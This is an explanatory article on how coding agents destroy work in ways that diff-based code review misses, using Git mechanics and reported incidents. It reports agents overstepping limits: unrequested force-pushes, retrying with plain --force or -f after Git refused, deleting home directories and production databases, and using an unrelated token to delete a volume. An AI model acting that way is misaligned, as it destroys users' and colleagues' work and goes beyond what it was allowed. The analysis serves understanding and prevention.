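# Why coding agents make destructive mistakes that code review misses

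## What can a coding agent change, and what does a reviewer see?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a programming task. Common ones include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Programmers use them for bug fixes, upgrades and whole features. Agents work with the same commands as the person who started them, and often the same access rights, so they can also delete or overwrite things that nobody asked them to touch, such as a colleague's work or the contents of a database. Software teams usually catch mistakes through code review, in which a second person reads the changed lines before they become part of the shared code. Some of the damage that agents do never appears in those lines, partly because of how agents work and partly because of how Git, the program most teams use to track versions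 of their code, stores and displays a change.

### The agent's loop

Willison's *Designing agentic loops* (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, so nothing on the disk changes until the program around it, called the harness, runs a command the model has written. The harness also passes the model its input and applies the rules about what the agent may do. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, treat the model, harness and operating system as three separate layers.

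Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The user types a request. The harness places it in a longer text, the prompt, and sends that to the model. The model answers with either a final message or a request to run a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, so the model's next choice can take the output into account. The cycle ends when the model returns a final message.

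A single request can lead an agent to run hundreds of commands, according to Bolin. In a smaller example from the UT Austin slides, a user asks the agent to fix how a program handles empty searches and to run the relevant checks. In response, the harness starts six processes. One searches the code, two run tests, one displays the changes so far, and two check style and types.

The model's information about the current project comes from its prompt. At the start of a Codex session, the prompt contains general instructions, the permission rules, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and the type of command line in use. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists more for its own harness, which also has access to the current Git branch, uncommitted changes and recent history, and which inserts a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. Otherwise,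 information about the repository (the project's files and their history) comes from the output of commands the model requests. Each output shows the state of the repository when the command ran. If the agent looked at a branch forty commands ago, the prompt still contains that old output, even if colleagues have changed the branch since.

Information the agent read earlier can also drop out of the prompt. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost this way.

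A coding agent can change much more than it can see. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command its user could run, including Git, package managers and system utilities. The settings determine whether a person looks at each command first. When Willison wrote about coding agents in September 2025, they asked by default for approval of almost every command, and users who found this tedious could turn the prompts off. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a classifier automatically checks most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, so the user no longer approves commands one by one.

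The agent also decides when the work is finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The agent then returns something it believes works. It bases that belief on the same prompt that guided its commands, so its final judgement also leaves out anything missing from the prompt.

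### Git in one small graph

A commit is a saved version of a project in Git. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* explains that a commit points to a snapshot of the project's files and to any parents, the commits that came directly before it. The first commit has no parent, a normal commit has one, and a commit that joins separate lines of work has two or more. These links between commits form the project's history.

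A branch is a movable label on one commit, stored as a tiny file that contains the commit's identifier. When a programmer commits on a branch, Git moves the label forward to the new commit. The main branch, usually named `main`, works the same way. Git finds a branch's history by starting at the label and following parents backwards. If someone moves the label to a commit on a different line of history, the branch no longer includes the commits that could be reached only from the old position, although Git does not erase them at once.

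The working tree is the set of files that a programmer opens and edits. Edits there aren't part of any snapshot until someone commits them. Files that nobody has ever added to Git, such as a file of local passwords or an hour of notes, are untracked. Git has no copy of them, so it can't restore them if a command deletes them.

Each programmer and each agent works in a local copy of the repository, and the team shares another copy on a server such as GitHub. The two copies do not sync automatically. Fetching downloads the server's new commits. Pushing sends local commits to the server and moves the server's branch label to match. The local copy also records where the server's branches were at the last fetch, and this record can be out of date.

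Git's manual page for the push command has a small graph that shows where the trouble comes from. With labels added for the present subject, it looks like this:

```
       B         main in the agent's copy
      /
 ----X---A       main on the server
```

The agent and a colleague both started from commit X. The colleague made commit A and pushed it. The agent, which had not fetched A, made commit B. If the agent tries an ordinary push, Git rejects it because the server's current commit must be an ancestor of the commit that replaces it, and A is not an ancestor of B.

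The agent can keep both pieces of work in two common ways. It can fetch A and merge, which creates a commit C with both A and B as parents. Or it can fetch A and rebase, which re-creates its commits on top of a different starting point. In this case, Git applies the change between X and B to A, creating a new commit D. The server will accept C or D, since A is an ancestor of each.

The agent can also force-push, which switches off the check and moves the server's label straight from A to B. Commit A stays on the server without a label until Git's clean-up routine removes it, and everyone who fetches `main` from then on builds on B without A's changes. The manual reserves the forced push for cases "where you do mean to lose history". Git then prints a line with a plus sign, the old and new identifiers and the branch name, but it does not list the dropped commits or who wrote them.

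Forced pushes are nonetheless routine. A rebase replaces old commits with new ones, so if the old ones are already on the server, an ordinary push of the rebased branch will fail. That is why Git's *Rebasing* warns against rebasing commits that other people may have based work on. In *git rebase*, Evans asked programmers about bad experiences with the command and why anyone would force-push a shared branch. Some needed to bring a shared feature branch up to date with `main`. Others were used to force-pushing their private branches and did it to a shared one by accident.

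Git often allows recovery through the reflog, a record in the local copy of where each branch pointed before. Evans describes undoing a bad rebase by finding the reflog entry from just before the rebase began and setting the branch back to that commit. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the commit is no longer part of the branch. But the reflog covers only what happened in that one copy. If the agent never fetched A, its reflog won't contain A, and somebody has to look for it on the colleague's machine. The reflog also has no entries for files that nobody committed.

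### What a pull request shows

When a change is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another. Reviewers see a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes, and a discussion alongside it.

GitHub's *Branches* defines the diff as the comparison between the merge base, which is the most recent commit that both branches have in common, and the latest commit on the branch under review. Suppose that B in the graph above is on its own branch and the agent proposes to merge it into `main`. The merge base is X, so the reviewer sees the difference between X and B, without the colleague's changes in A. This is a sensible choice for judging a proposal, because if GitHub compared A with B directly, the diff would change every time somebody updated `main`, and reviewers would find it harder to see what the proposal itself introduces.

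A diff compares two snapshots and doesn't record how the agent got from one to the other. One agent may write a fix in a single clean edit. Another may delete a folder, restore an older copy of the parts Git tracks, and force-push twice before it arrives at the same files. If both agents start from the same snapshot and end with the same snapshot, the reviewer sees the same diff.

Some of the information missing from the diff appears elsewhere on GitHub. Since 2018, GitHub has listed forced pushes in a pull request's "Conversation" timeline, with a link to a comparison of the commits before and after (*Force push timeline event*, 2018). DevClass reported that a separate page, the Activity View, lets a reader find a forced push on a particular branch and compare the repository before and after it. A reviewer who stays on the tab with the changed files will miss forced pushes, and has no particular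 reason to open the Activity View when the forced push was to an unrelated branch.

Claude Code also writes every message, command and result to a file on the user's own machine, but the pull request that a reviewer sees does not include that file.

A coding agent can also delete untracked files and uncommitted edits. No commit contains these, so comparing commits cannot reveal their loss. The same is true of damage to databases, outside services and live deployments (the running copies of the software that customers use). Anthropic describes a similar limit on Claude Code's undo feature, which saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but cannot undo actions on remote systems.

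Review can also come too late. A reviewer can reject the code changes in a pull request, but a command that drops a database table takes effect when the harness runs it, perhaps an hour before the pull request exists.

### Locally correct steps and non-local effects

An ordinary bug is in the lines under review. In the UT Austin example, the user wants an empty search to print no results and return the code 0, which signals success. If the agent writes a line that returns 1, anyone who knows the requirement can see the mistake in the diff, even if it breaks something far away, such as a nightly script that calls the search program. A reviewer may well overlook the mistake anyway.

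A locally correct step is an action that would be right if the state the agent has seen were all that mattered. Suppose an agent pushes a commit to a branch, notices a spelling mistake in it, and force-pushes a corrected version. Git's manual allows this if nobody has fetched the earlier commit and started building on it, and nobody had when the agent last looked. Calling the step locally correct does not excuse the agent, which could have fetched again before pushing. If the agent sees a colleague's commit on the branch and overwrites it anyway, the step is not locally correct, because it is wrong even on the agent's own information.

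A non-local effect is a change to something the agent did not inspect. A developer's account on Karakun's site (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code ran a series of ordinary-looking commands that emptied the main branches of two repositories. One of its pushes also triggered a production deployment that it had not checked for, and the live site survived only because the build failed. A diff could not have shown the deployment, but it would have shown that 151 files were about to be deleted from one repository and 723 from the other. Neither the agent nor anyone else looked at the diff before the commits.

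The Karakun accident supports one claim about coding agents better than another. The first claim is that steps that each look sound can add up to destruction, in everyday use as well as in theory. The accident is an example, but the claim would be much less interesting if most accidents began with a single command that was plainly wrong given what the agent had already read, or with an instruction the agent had read and ignored. The second claim is that diff review is poor at catching this class of mistake. The accident offers evidence for and against this claim, which would be false if the damage usually appeared as deleted lines in a pull request, where a careful reader could stop it before the merge.

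## How can a series of reasonable Git commands destroy work?

Git checks very little before it carries out a command. It refuses an ordinary push that would drop commits from a branch on the server, but it will move a local branch to any commit the user names, and it will commit the deletion of every file in a project without asking for confirmation. A wrong command can therefore succeed, and an agent that treats success as confirmation that the command was right will carry on. This happened in the Karakun accident. Two simpler cases show more clearly how each command leads to the next. The cases are invented, but the commands behave as they would in real use.

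### Forcing a push after an amendment

An agent and a colleague share a branch named `search`, whose latest commit is A. The agent adds commit B and pushes it. While the agent works on other files, the colleague fetches B, adds commit C on top and pushes it.

The agent then finds a spelling mistake in B and runs `git commit --amend`. Git never edits an existing commit, so it creates a replacement, B', with A as its parent, and moves the agent's local label to it.

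```
       B'         search in the agent's copy
      /
 ----A---B---C    search on the server
```

The agent has seen that B was the last commit on the branch and that it wrote B itself, so it infers that replacing B will affect nobody else. That was true until the colleague built on B.

Next the agent runs `git push`, and Git rejects the push because C is not an ancestor of B'. The agent attributes the rejection to its own amendment, which replaced a commit that was already on the server. Git always rejects an ordinary push after that, so the push would have failed even if the colleague had pushed nothing. But the agent wrongly assumes that its amendment is the only cause. It cannot tell from the amendment whether somebody else has also pushed.

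An agent can find support for its explanation in Git's manual, which permits a forced push after amending a commit, provided nobody has built on the old commit. The agent has amended a commit, but it has not checked whether anyone has built on the old one.

The agent runs `git push --force`, which moves the server's label from C to B', so the branch no longer contains the colleague's work. The old identifier in Git's output belongs to C, a commit the agent has never seen. If the agent compared that identifier with B's, it would discover the mistake, but the push would already have happened.

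Plain `--force` can also change branches the agent didn't mean to touch, because it applies to every branch in the push. Git has a setting that makes a push update every branch with the same name locally and on the remote. With that setting, according to the Git manual, a forced push can overwrite other branches, including ones where the local copy is only out of date. An agent trying to correct one spelling mistake could replace several branches it never looked at with older versions.

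The colleague's copy still holds C, so somebody can restore it, but Evans describes in *git rebase* how messy this gets. The colleague's next pull stops with an error about divergent branches, and people who aren't comfortable with Git may lose more commits while trying to fix it. The missing work may then be spread over several people's machines.

Agents sometimes amend a commit they have already pushed and then force-push the result. In August 2025, the GitHub user zeroasterisk reported this in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, in the issue *should always require user confirmation before git push --force*. The agent had committed and pushed a change that the user liked, and the user then asked about a bug. The agent fixed the bug, amended the pushed commit, and ran `git push --force`, although the requests listed in the issue included neither amending nor force-pushing. The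 issue doesn't mention any lost commits, so it is evidence that agents do this, but not that it caused damage. The agent was running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

In *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, the blogger 孫昊 describes losing work, at least for a while. One person had started two agent sessions that were working on the same repository and pushing to the same main branch. The second session's push overwrote the first one's commits, which contained changes to four files and about 30 minutes of work. 孫昊 got the repository back to a clean state in under five minutes.

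### Why the safer form of force-push can fail

A more careful way to force a push is `--force-with-lease`, which overwrites the server's branch only if its actual position matches the local copy's record of it. A mismatch means somebody has changed the branch since the last fetch, so Git refuses the push. Atlassian's *Git’s push --force* gives an example in which Bob rebases a branch that Alice has meanwhile pushed to. Bob's record is out of date, so Git refuses the push that would have overwritten Alice's commits.

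It would also protect the colleague's commit in the invented case, as long as the agent's copy had not fetched C. The agent's record would show `search` at B while the server had it at C.

However, any fetch updates the record, even if nobody reads the new commits. Suppose the agent works in a folder that a programmer also has open in an editor, and the editor fetches in the background. The record and the server now both have `search` at C, so the comparison succeeds and Git forces the push. The push replaces C on the branch with the agent's commit B', which contains none of C's changes.

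Bjarmason (2017), in *push*, an addition to Git's documentation, pointed out that Microsoft's VS Code editor can fetch automatically and so bypass the protection of `--force-with-lease`. The manual now warns that a background process "trivially" defeats it. Evans notes that the flag also gives no protection to someone who deliberately runs `git fetch` immediately before pushing.

The developer behind the Karakun account had assumed that `--force-with-lease` was safe, and tested it. The server's branch had two commits that the local branch lacked, and a fetch had already downloaded them. The push went through and discarded both. The developer points out that an agent may itself run the fetch while trying to work out what is going on. The fetch is useful only if the agent then reads the new commits. If it pushes without reading them, it overwrites commits that `--force-with-lease` would have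 protected by rejecting the push if the agent had not fetched.

A background fetch also removes a warning that the agent would otherwise get earlier. If the server's latest commit is missing from the local copy, *git push* prints a message that the server "contains work that you do not have locally", usually because another repository has pushed to the same branch. Junio Hamano, Git's maintainer, proposed this separate message so that users would fetch and evaluate the situation before deciding what to do. Once something has fetched C, Git instead prints a more general message that the local branch is behind the server's. The agent would get the same message if it had amended B and nobody else had touched the branch.

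The table shows what the agent would encounter after amending B, depending on what the colleague has done and what the agent's copy has downloaded. The last column adds the `--force-if-includes` flag.

| State of `search` | Message after an ordinary push | `--force-with-lease` | Both flags together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has pushed C | Local branch is behind | Replaces B, as intended | Replaces B, as intended |
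| Colleague has pushed C, agent's copy has not fetched it | Server has work you lack | Refuses | Refuses |
| Colleague has pushed C, a background fetch has downloaded it | Local branch is behind | Drops C | Refuses |

Git added the `--force-if-includes` flag to `push` to address this gap. With the flag, Git checks the local branch's reflog and forces the push only if the latest commit fetched from the server is listed there or is an ancestor of a listed commit. In the invented case, the reflog of `search` contains A, B and B'. If the server is at B, Git finds B in the reflog and lets the agent replace it. If the server is at C, Git rejects the push because C is neither in the reflog nor an ancestor of any commit there, even though the agent's copy contains C.

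`--force-if-includes` does nothing unless the user also passes `--force-with-lease`. And because it checks everything the branch has ever pointed to, it would allow a push from an agent that had merged commit C into the branch and then discarded the merge. The check shows that the local branch once included C, but not that the agent meant to remove it.

A user can also name the commit they expect to be on the server. If the agent had written `--force-with-lease=search:` followed by B's identifier, Git would have refused the push regardless of what the editor had fetched. The manual suggests tagging the starting commit before rewriting any commits, then using that tag in the push. According to the Karakun developer, almost nobody specifies the expected commit.

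These flags can help only if the agent accepts a refusal. Two weeks after the accident with the emptied branches, the same developer was using Claude Code in another repository when the agent amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`. Git refused because the agent's record of the server was out of date. Without fetching or looking at the server's branch, the agent immediately repeated the push with plain `--force`, which switches off the check that had just failed. Nothing was lost, because the push replaced only the agent's own earlier version of the commit. The agent had guessed correctly about the branch, but it had no more evidence than the agent in the invented case, which guessed wrong.

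Omosanya describes a similar mistake with a different command. Claude tried to stage a group of files that included personal notes, which Omosanya had told Git to ignore. Git refused and printed a hint that `-f` would add the file anyway. Claude used `-f`, committed the notes and pushed them. In both accidents the agent treated an error as instructions for finishing the command, when it was also evidence that the command might be wrong. The notes turned out to be harmless, but the clean-up involved removing the file, amending the commit and force-pushing, which would have dropped a colleague's commit if one had arrived in between.

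### Throwing away a finished rebase

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat the user's own rewritten history as outdated. In this invented case, the main branch consists of commits A, B and C. A developer started a branch from A, added D and E, and pushed them. The developer then rebased the branch onto C to bring it up to date, but went home before pushing the result.

```
   B---C---D'---E'    search in the developer's copy
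  /
 A
  \
   D---E              search on the server
```

C had changed the search function to return a limited number of results, and D had changed the same lines to handle empty searches. Because these changes conflicted, Git stopped the rebase and marked the conflicting lines in the file. The developer wrote a version with both features and continued the rebase. That version exists only in D' and E'.

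The next morning the developer asks an agent to add a test to the branch. The agent sensibly starts by running `git fetch` and `git status`. Git reports that the local branch and the server's branch "have diverged, and have 4 and 2 different commits each". The four local commits are B, C, D' and E', and the two on the server are D and E.

andreaswachowski (2021), in *How duplicate commits in Git happen*, shows this message, with the same numbers, in a transcript of an ordinary rebase. The author calls the phrase "different commits" technically correct but misleading. D' is the same piece of work as D on a new starting point. Git gives it a new identifier because it has a new parent, and counts it as a different commit. Below the counts, Git suggests using `git pull` to merge the server's branch into the local one, which makes it sound as though the server has something the developer lacks.

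The agent has seen two branches with different commits and a suggestion to bring in the server's version. It wrongly infers that the team has pushed newer work and that the local branch is out of date. The server actually has the old version of the developer's own commits. The same inference is often right in other cases, such as when colleagues have updated a branch that the developer hasn't touched for a month.

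Reading the log might not correct the agent's mistake. When Git rebases a commit, it keeps the date the author first wrote it, which is the date `git log` normally prints. In andreaswachowski's transcript, the old and new versions of each commit have the same time, down to the second. Git separately records when it created each commit, and the reflog records the start and finish of the rebase, but the agent would have to request either one.

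The agent has just updated `origin/search`, the local record of the server's branch. It then runs `git reset --hard origin/search`, which moves the local label from E' to E and overwrites the files to match. The command succeeds because Git doesn't do the ancestor check here that it does for pushes.

The agent runs the tests to check the reset, and they pass because the project is back in the working state the developer had before the rebase. The limit on results is gone from the branch, but so are its tests, which arrived with C. The agent infers that the reset did no harm, but passing means only that the old version is consistent with itself. The agent then adds its new test as commit F on top of E and pushes. Git accepts the push without force because E is an ancestor of F.

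The developer has lost the conflict resolution, so the conflict will come up again when somebody merges the branch into `main`. Whoever resolves it then may choose differently. The developer can still recover E' with the reflog method that Evans describes for a bad rebase, but only if they notice the loss in time.

Recovery would be harder if the developer had stopped halfway through the rebase, because the conflict resolution would still be uncommitted and a hard reset would overwrite it too. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* describes three modes of `git reset`. With `--soft`, Git moves the branch label and keeps the changes ready to commit. By default, it keeps the changes in the files but no longer ready to commit. Only `--hard` deletes them, and the reflog can't restore edits that were never committed.

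Following Git's suggestion to merge would have done less harm. In andreaswachowski's transcript, `git pull` produces a branch in which each of the two commits appears twice, and the developer might have to resolve the same conflict again, but both versions survive. The correct step was to leave the branch alone and force-push the rebased version over the old one. Both `--force-with-lease` and `--force-if-includes` would have allowed this, since the server was at E and the local branch had once pointed to E.

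The right response in this case is the one that did the damage in the previous case. Git describes both situations in nearly the same way, as two branches that share an ancestor and have different commits after it. *dealing with diverged git branches* (2024) lists several ways to resolve this and says there is "no one recipe". The agent needs to know who wrote the commits on each side and whether one set is a reworked version of the other, but the commit counts that Git prints don't show either.

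Two user reports describe similar accidents with `git reset --hard`. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* opens with an accident that its writer says really happened. The writer asked an agent to clean up a branch's history before a pull request. The agent ran a hard reset, dropped a commit from an hour earlier and reported success. A bug report on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a worse result. According to *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, an agent started several helper agents in the same folder, and they overwrote each other's edits. Attempts to recover with commands such as `git reset --hard` then wiped earlier uncommitted work. The agent then rewrote the lost code without first asking the user to save what was left. Both reports are single accounts by the people affected,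 and neither includes a full list of commands.

People make such mistakes without agents, too. Several programmers told Evans that they had permanently lost a week of work when they were new to rebasing. Many beginners don't know that Git can undo a rebase. An agent may well know about the reflog, but this only helps if it suspects it has lost work. In the invented case, the command succeeded and the tests passed, so the agent has little reason to suspect a loss.

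### A repair that deleted every file

The Karakun accident of August 2026 happened during routine maintenance of a project's dependencies, the outside code it relies on. The developer asked Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, for a script to clean up a build configuration file. The file was in YAML, a text format in which a misplaced space can make the whole file invalid. The script had a bug and produced invalid YAML.

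The agent wrote a test for the script, and the test imported it. The agent evidently expected the import only to make the script's functions available, so that the test could call them one at a time on harmless data. But importing the script also ran its main function, which cloned two repositories, wrote the broken configuration into them, committed it and pushed it to both main branches.

The agent wrongly assumed that importing the script would not run it. This mistake was less excusable than those in the invented cases, because the agent had written the script itself and the call was in the text. The step does not meet the definition of a locally correct step. It may also have been a chance mistake, since the agent avoided it in all five of the developer's later replays.

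The agent noticed when the build failed and correctly worked out that the latest commit on each main branch was bad and needed undoing. It chose `git revert`, which programmers generally consider safe because it creates a new commit that reverses an earlier one and never removes anything from the history. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* recommends it as the first choice for undoing a change that other people may already have.

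The agent ran the revert in a shallow clone, a copy of a repository that leaves out older history to save time and space. This one contained only the latest commit. The agent used three commands:

```
git revert --no-commit HEAD
git commit
git push origin main
```

`HEAD` is the currently checked-out commit, here the one with the broken YAML. A commit is a snapshot, so to revert one, Git compares it with its parent's snapshot to find what changed, then applies the opposite. In a full clone, the parent has the same files and only one differs, so the revert changes that file back.

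The commit's parent was missing from the shallow clone, although it still existed on the server. Git's *Shallow commits* explains that Git treats the oldest commits in a shallow clone as if they had no parents. Otherwise, commands that follow the history backwards would run into missing commits. A commit without a parent is normally the first in a project, so Git compares it with an empty project and counts every file in it as new.

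```
Full clone:       P ---- H     compared with P, H changed one file
Shallow clone:           H     compared with nothing, H created every file
```

Reverting a commit that created every file deletes every file. Git prepared to delete 151 files in one repository and 723 in the other, and returned a success code. The agent inferred that it had reversed the edit to the configuration file. It wrongly assumed that reverting the latest commit does the same thing in every copy of the repository.

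The `--no-commit` option makes Git prepare the reversal without committing it, so that the user can inspect it first. For example, `git diff --cached --stat` lists the files that are about to change. The agent used the option but skipped the inspection. By default, `git commit` also prints how many files it changed, so the agent probably had the numbers 151 and 723 in its prompt before it pushed, unless it suppressed this output. The developer's account does not include the output.

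Git accepted both pushes without force because its check on pushes protects the commits in a branch's history, and the new commits sat directly on top of the old ones. The latest snapshot was empty, but the old commits still had all their files. This made the accident easier to repair than the forced push in the invented case, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch. The agent switched to full clones, restored both repositories and then told the developer what had happened.

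One of the deletion commits had started a production deployment on Vercel, a service that builds and publishes websites, and restoring the files did not undo it. The build failed, so Vercel kept serving the previous version of the site. If the revert had deleted only part of the project and the rest could still be built, the damaged version could have replaced the live site before the agent restored the files.

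## What did the agent not know when it did the damage?

In the Git accidents, the agent didn't know some small fact, such as that a colleague had just pushed a commit or that its clone was missing older history. Agents that delete home directories and live databases tend to lack equally small facts. In most cases, the agent didn't know what a name referred to, which system was live, who else depended on something, or whether a document was still true. It could usually have found out with one more command. Nearly all the accounts come from the people affected or the companies involved, but there is also a controlled experiment on outdated documents.

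### Names that refer to something else

A command names what it acts on, but the computer works out what the name refers to only when the command runs. On a Mac or Linux machine, programs find the user's home directory through a variable called `HOME`, which normally holds a path such as `/Users/anna`. This directory contains the user's documents and settings, and often all their projects. If a command contains `$HOME`, the computer replaces it with whatever the variable holds at that moment.

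In July 2026, several programmers reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. One was Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI. According to AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026), a helper agent reviewing work got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf` on his home directory. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Shumer stopped it partway through, but he had already lost almost everything on his Mac.

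Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, investigated "a handful of reports" and gave a cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The model tries to change `$HOME` so that it refers to a temporary directory, then deletes the real home directory by mistake. Changing the variable is a common trick in testing, because the program under test then reads and writes its settings in a scratch folder and leaves the user's own settings alone. The danger comes when the agent cleans up. These invented commands show one way it can go wrong:

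```
HOME=/tmp/review-7 ./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

A variable set in front of a command keeps that value only for that command. The tests run with the scratch folder as their home directory, but on the next line `$HOME` refers to the user's own folder again. The setting can also lapse if the agent changes the variable for a whole command-line session and the harness runs the next command in a new one. The agent's prompt contains the line that set the variable, but nothing in it shows that the setting has lapsed. Deleting `$HOME` is a locally correct step because it would be right if the setting still applied. Running `echo "$HOME"` first would have printed the real path.

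Sottiaux called the deletions an "honest mistake". He said they happened most often when users had given Codex full access and turned off both the automatic review of risky commands and the sandbox, which restricts the files the agent's commands can change. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, goes further and says that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. In that mode, only the model can check what `$HOME` refers to before the command runs.

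OpenAI promised a post-mortem within days, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Two short, second-hand summaries describe what followed. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* attributes the deletions to the agent reusing system variables such as `$HOME` in commands meant to clean up temporary files. According to the same summary, OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse such variables, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and trained the model further against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now checks a deletion command's target before running it. Both summaries agree with Sottiaux's original explanation.

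An agent can cause the same accident with a variable of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it when the agent finished. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, and the script correctly identified the home directory as one. But the clean-up step after the test used the same variable name as the test, so it deleted the home directory. Guillemot lost 700 GB of files, including a week's work, and later recovered most of it from Git, session logs and other sources.

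Before the deletion, Anthropic's harness had rated the work as risky and switched from Claude Fable to Opus 4.8, an older model. Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable, the stronger model, might have noticed the reused name, but nobody appears to have run the same test with both models.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains that zsh, the usual command-line program on a Mac, replaces `~` with the path of the home directory. If a faulty script creates a folder literally named `~`, an agent that tries to remove it with `rm -rf ~` will delete the home directory instead.

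Folders can also mislead an agent about where files are stored. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files while rebuilding a test copy of a project. The developer later removed the post, but TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports the cause it gave. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy, though, contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. When the agent cleared out the test copy, its clean-up followed the junctions and deleted the originals.

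Judging by the paths, the agent had followed its instruction, because every path it deleted began inside the test copy. The clean-up also destroyed the part of the Git repository that stores file contents, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. The figures are uncertain because the account rests on a single post that has since been deleted, but junctions do allow a path that begins inside one folder to lead to files outside it.

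### A live database treated as a disposable one

Software teams usually keep at least two copies of a system. Customers use the production copy, and programmers try out changes on a test or staging copy, where a mistake does little harm. The copies are meant to resemble each other, so they have the same tables and accept the same commands. Often the only visible difference is an address in a settings file.

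In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the production database of a personal website. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) traces the deletion to a specific command from Prisma, a tool for managing database structure.

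Prisma keeps a folder of migrations, files that each record one change to a database's structure. Running all of them in order on an empty database rebuilds that structure. To work out what structure the migrations produce, Prisma empties a scratch database, called the shadow database, and runs them there. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two structures, and gave the production database's address in the `--shadow-database-url` option. Prisma emptied the production database and began rebuilding its structure.

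The migrations folder was also out of date. It had no record of the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those tables disappeared completely. The reset affected all 22 tables, and the site lost its user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer could restore much of this from backups and other copies, but still had to rebuild parts of the site.

Antipov says that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, but the command doesn't prove this. The agent may have known that the database was live but not that Prisma empties whatever database it receives in that option. A person reading the command could make the same mistake, because `diff` sounds like a command that only reads.

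Vaughan reports that another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database after GPT-5.6 decided to run "destructive integration tests". Integration tests check whether the parts of a system work together, and some empty the database first, which is harmless on a test copy. The phrase suggests that the agent mistook the production database for a test copy, but Vaughan doesn't establish what the agent had seen of the database's address, so the cause is less certain than in the Prisma case.

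### What else depended on the PocketOS volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The data was on a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

The fullest account is by the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when a login or key did not match what the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume. That required a token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to act for a Railway customer. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent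 sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's identifier, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the central facts but contradicts the most serious claim, that the data was lost.

| Claim | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| One request deleted the production volume | Yes | Confirmed, with the same command |
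| The token was too powerful | Made for domains, but could delete volumes | Confirmed: it gave access to the whole account |
| The agent was working in staging | Yes | Not addressed; the agent was "fixing something unrelated" |
| The backups went too | Yes, leaving one from three months earlier | They looked unavailable, but Railway had offsite copies |
| The data was lost | Still missing after 30 hours | Recovered in full |

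Crane wrote his account on the Saturday, when Railway could not yet tell him whether the data was recoverable. By 27 April he had posted that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Articles that describe a permanent loss are therefore incomplete. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) treats the data from the three months before the accident as lost, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data.

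Press accounts also disagree about what the agent was asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the task was "infrastructure optimisation" and that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post contains neither phrase, and he says that nobody asked for a deletion. If somebody had asked the agent to remove unused resources, deleting a volume would have been part of the job, and the mistake would have been choosing the wrong one. In Crane's account, the agent decided on its own to delete something. His account is the better guide because it is closer to the events and Railway also says that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

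The agent's reasons are harder to establish. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the volume's identifier was "shared across environments" or read Railway's documentation. The agent wrote this after the event, so it may not describe what actually led to the command, although many news reports called it a confession. It is also unclear whether staging and production shared a volume or the agent picked the identifier of the wrong one. Either way, the agent had not established which data the identifier referred to.

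The agent also did not know what depended on the volume. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume also removed the backups from view. Rental businesses depended on it too. When people arrived to collect cars on the Saturday morning, the businesses had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing them from payment histories, calendars and emails. The agent's request contained a token and an identifier, but no information about these dependencies.

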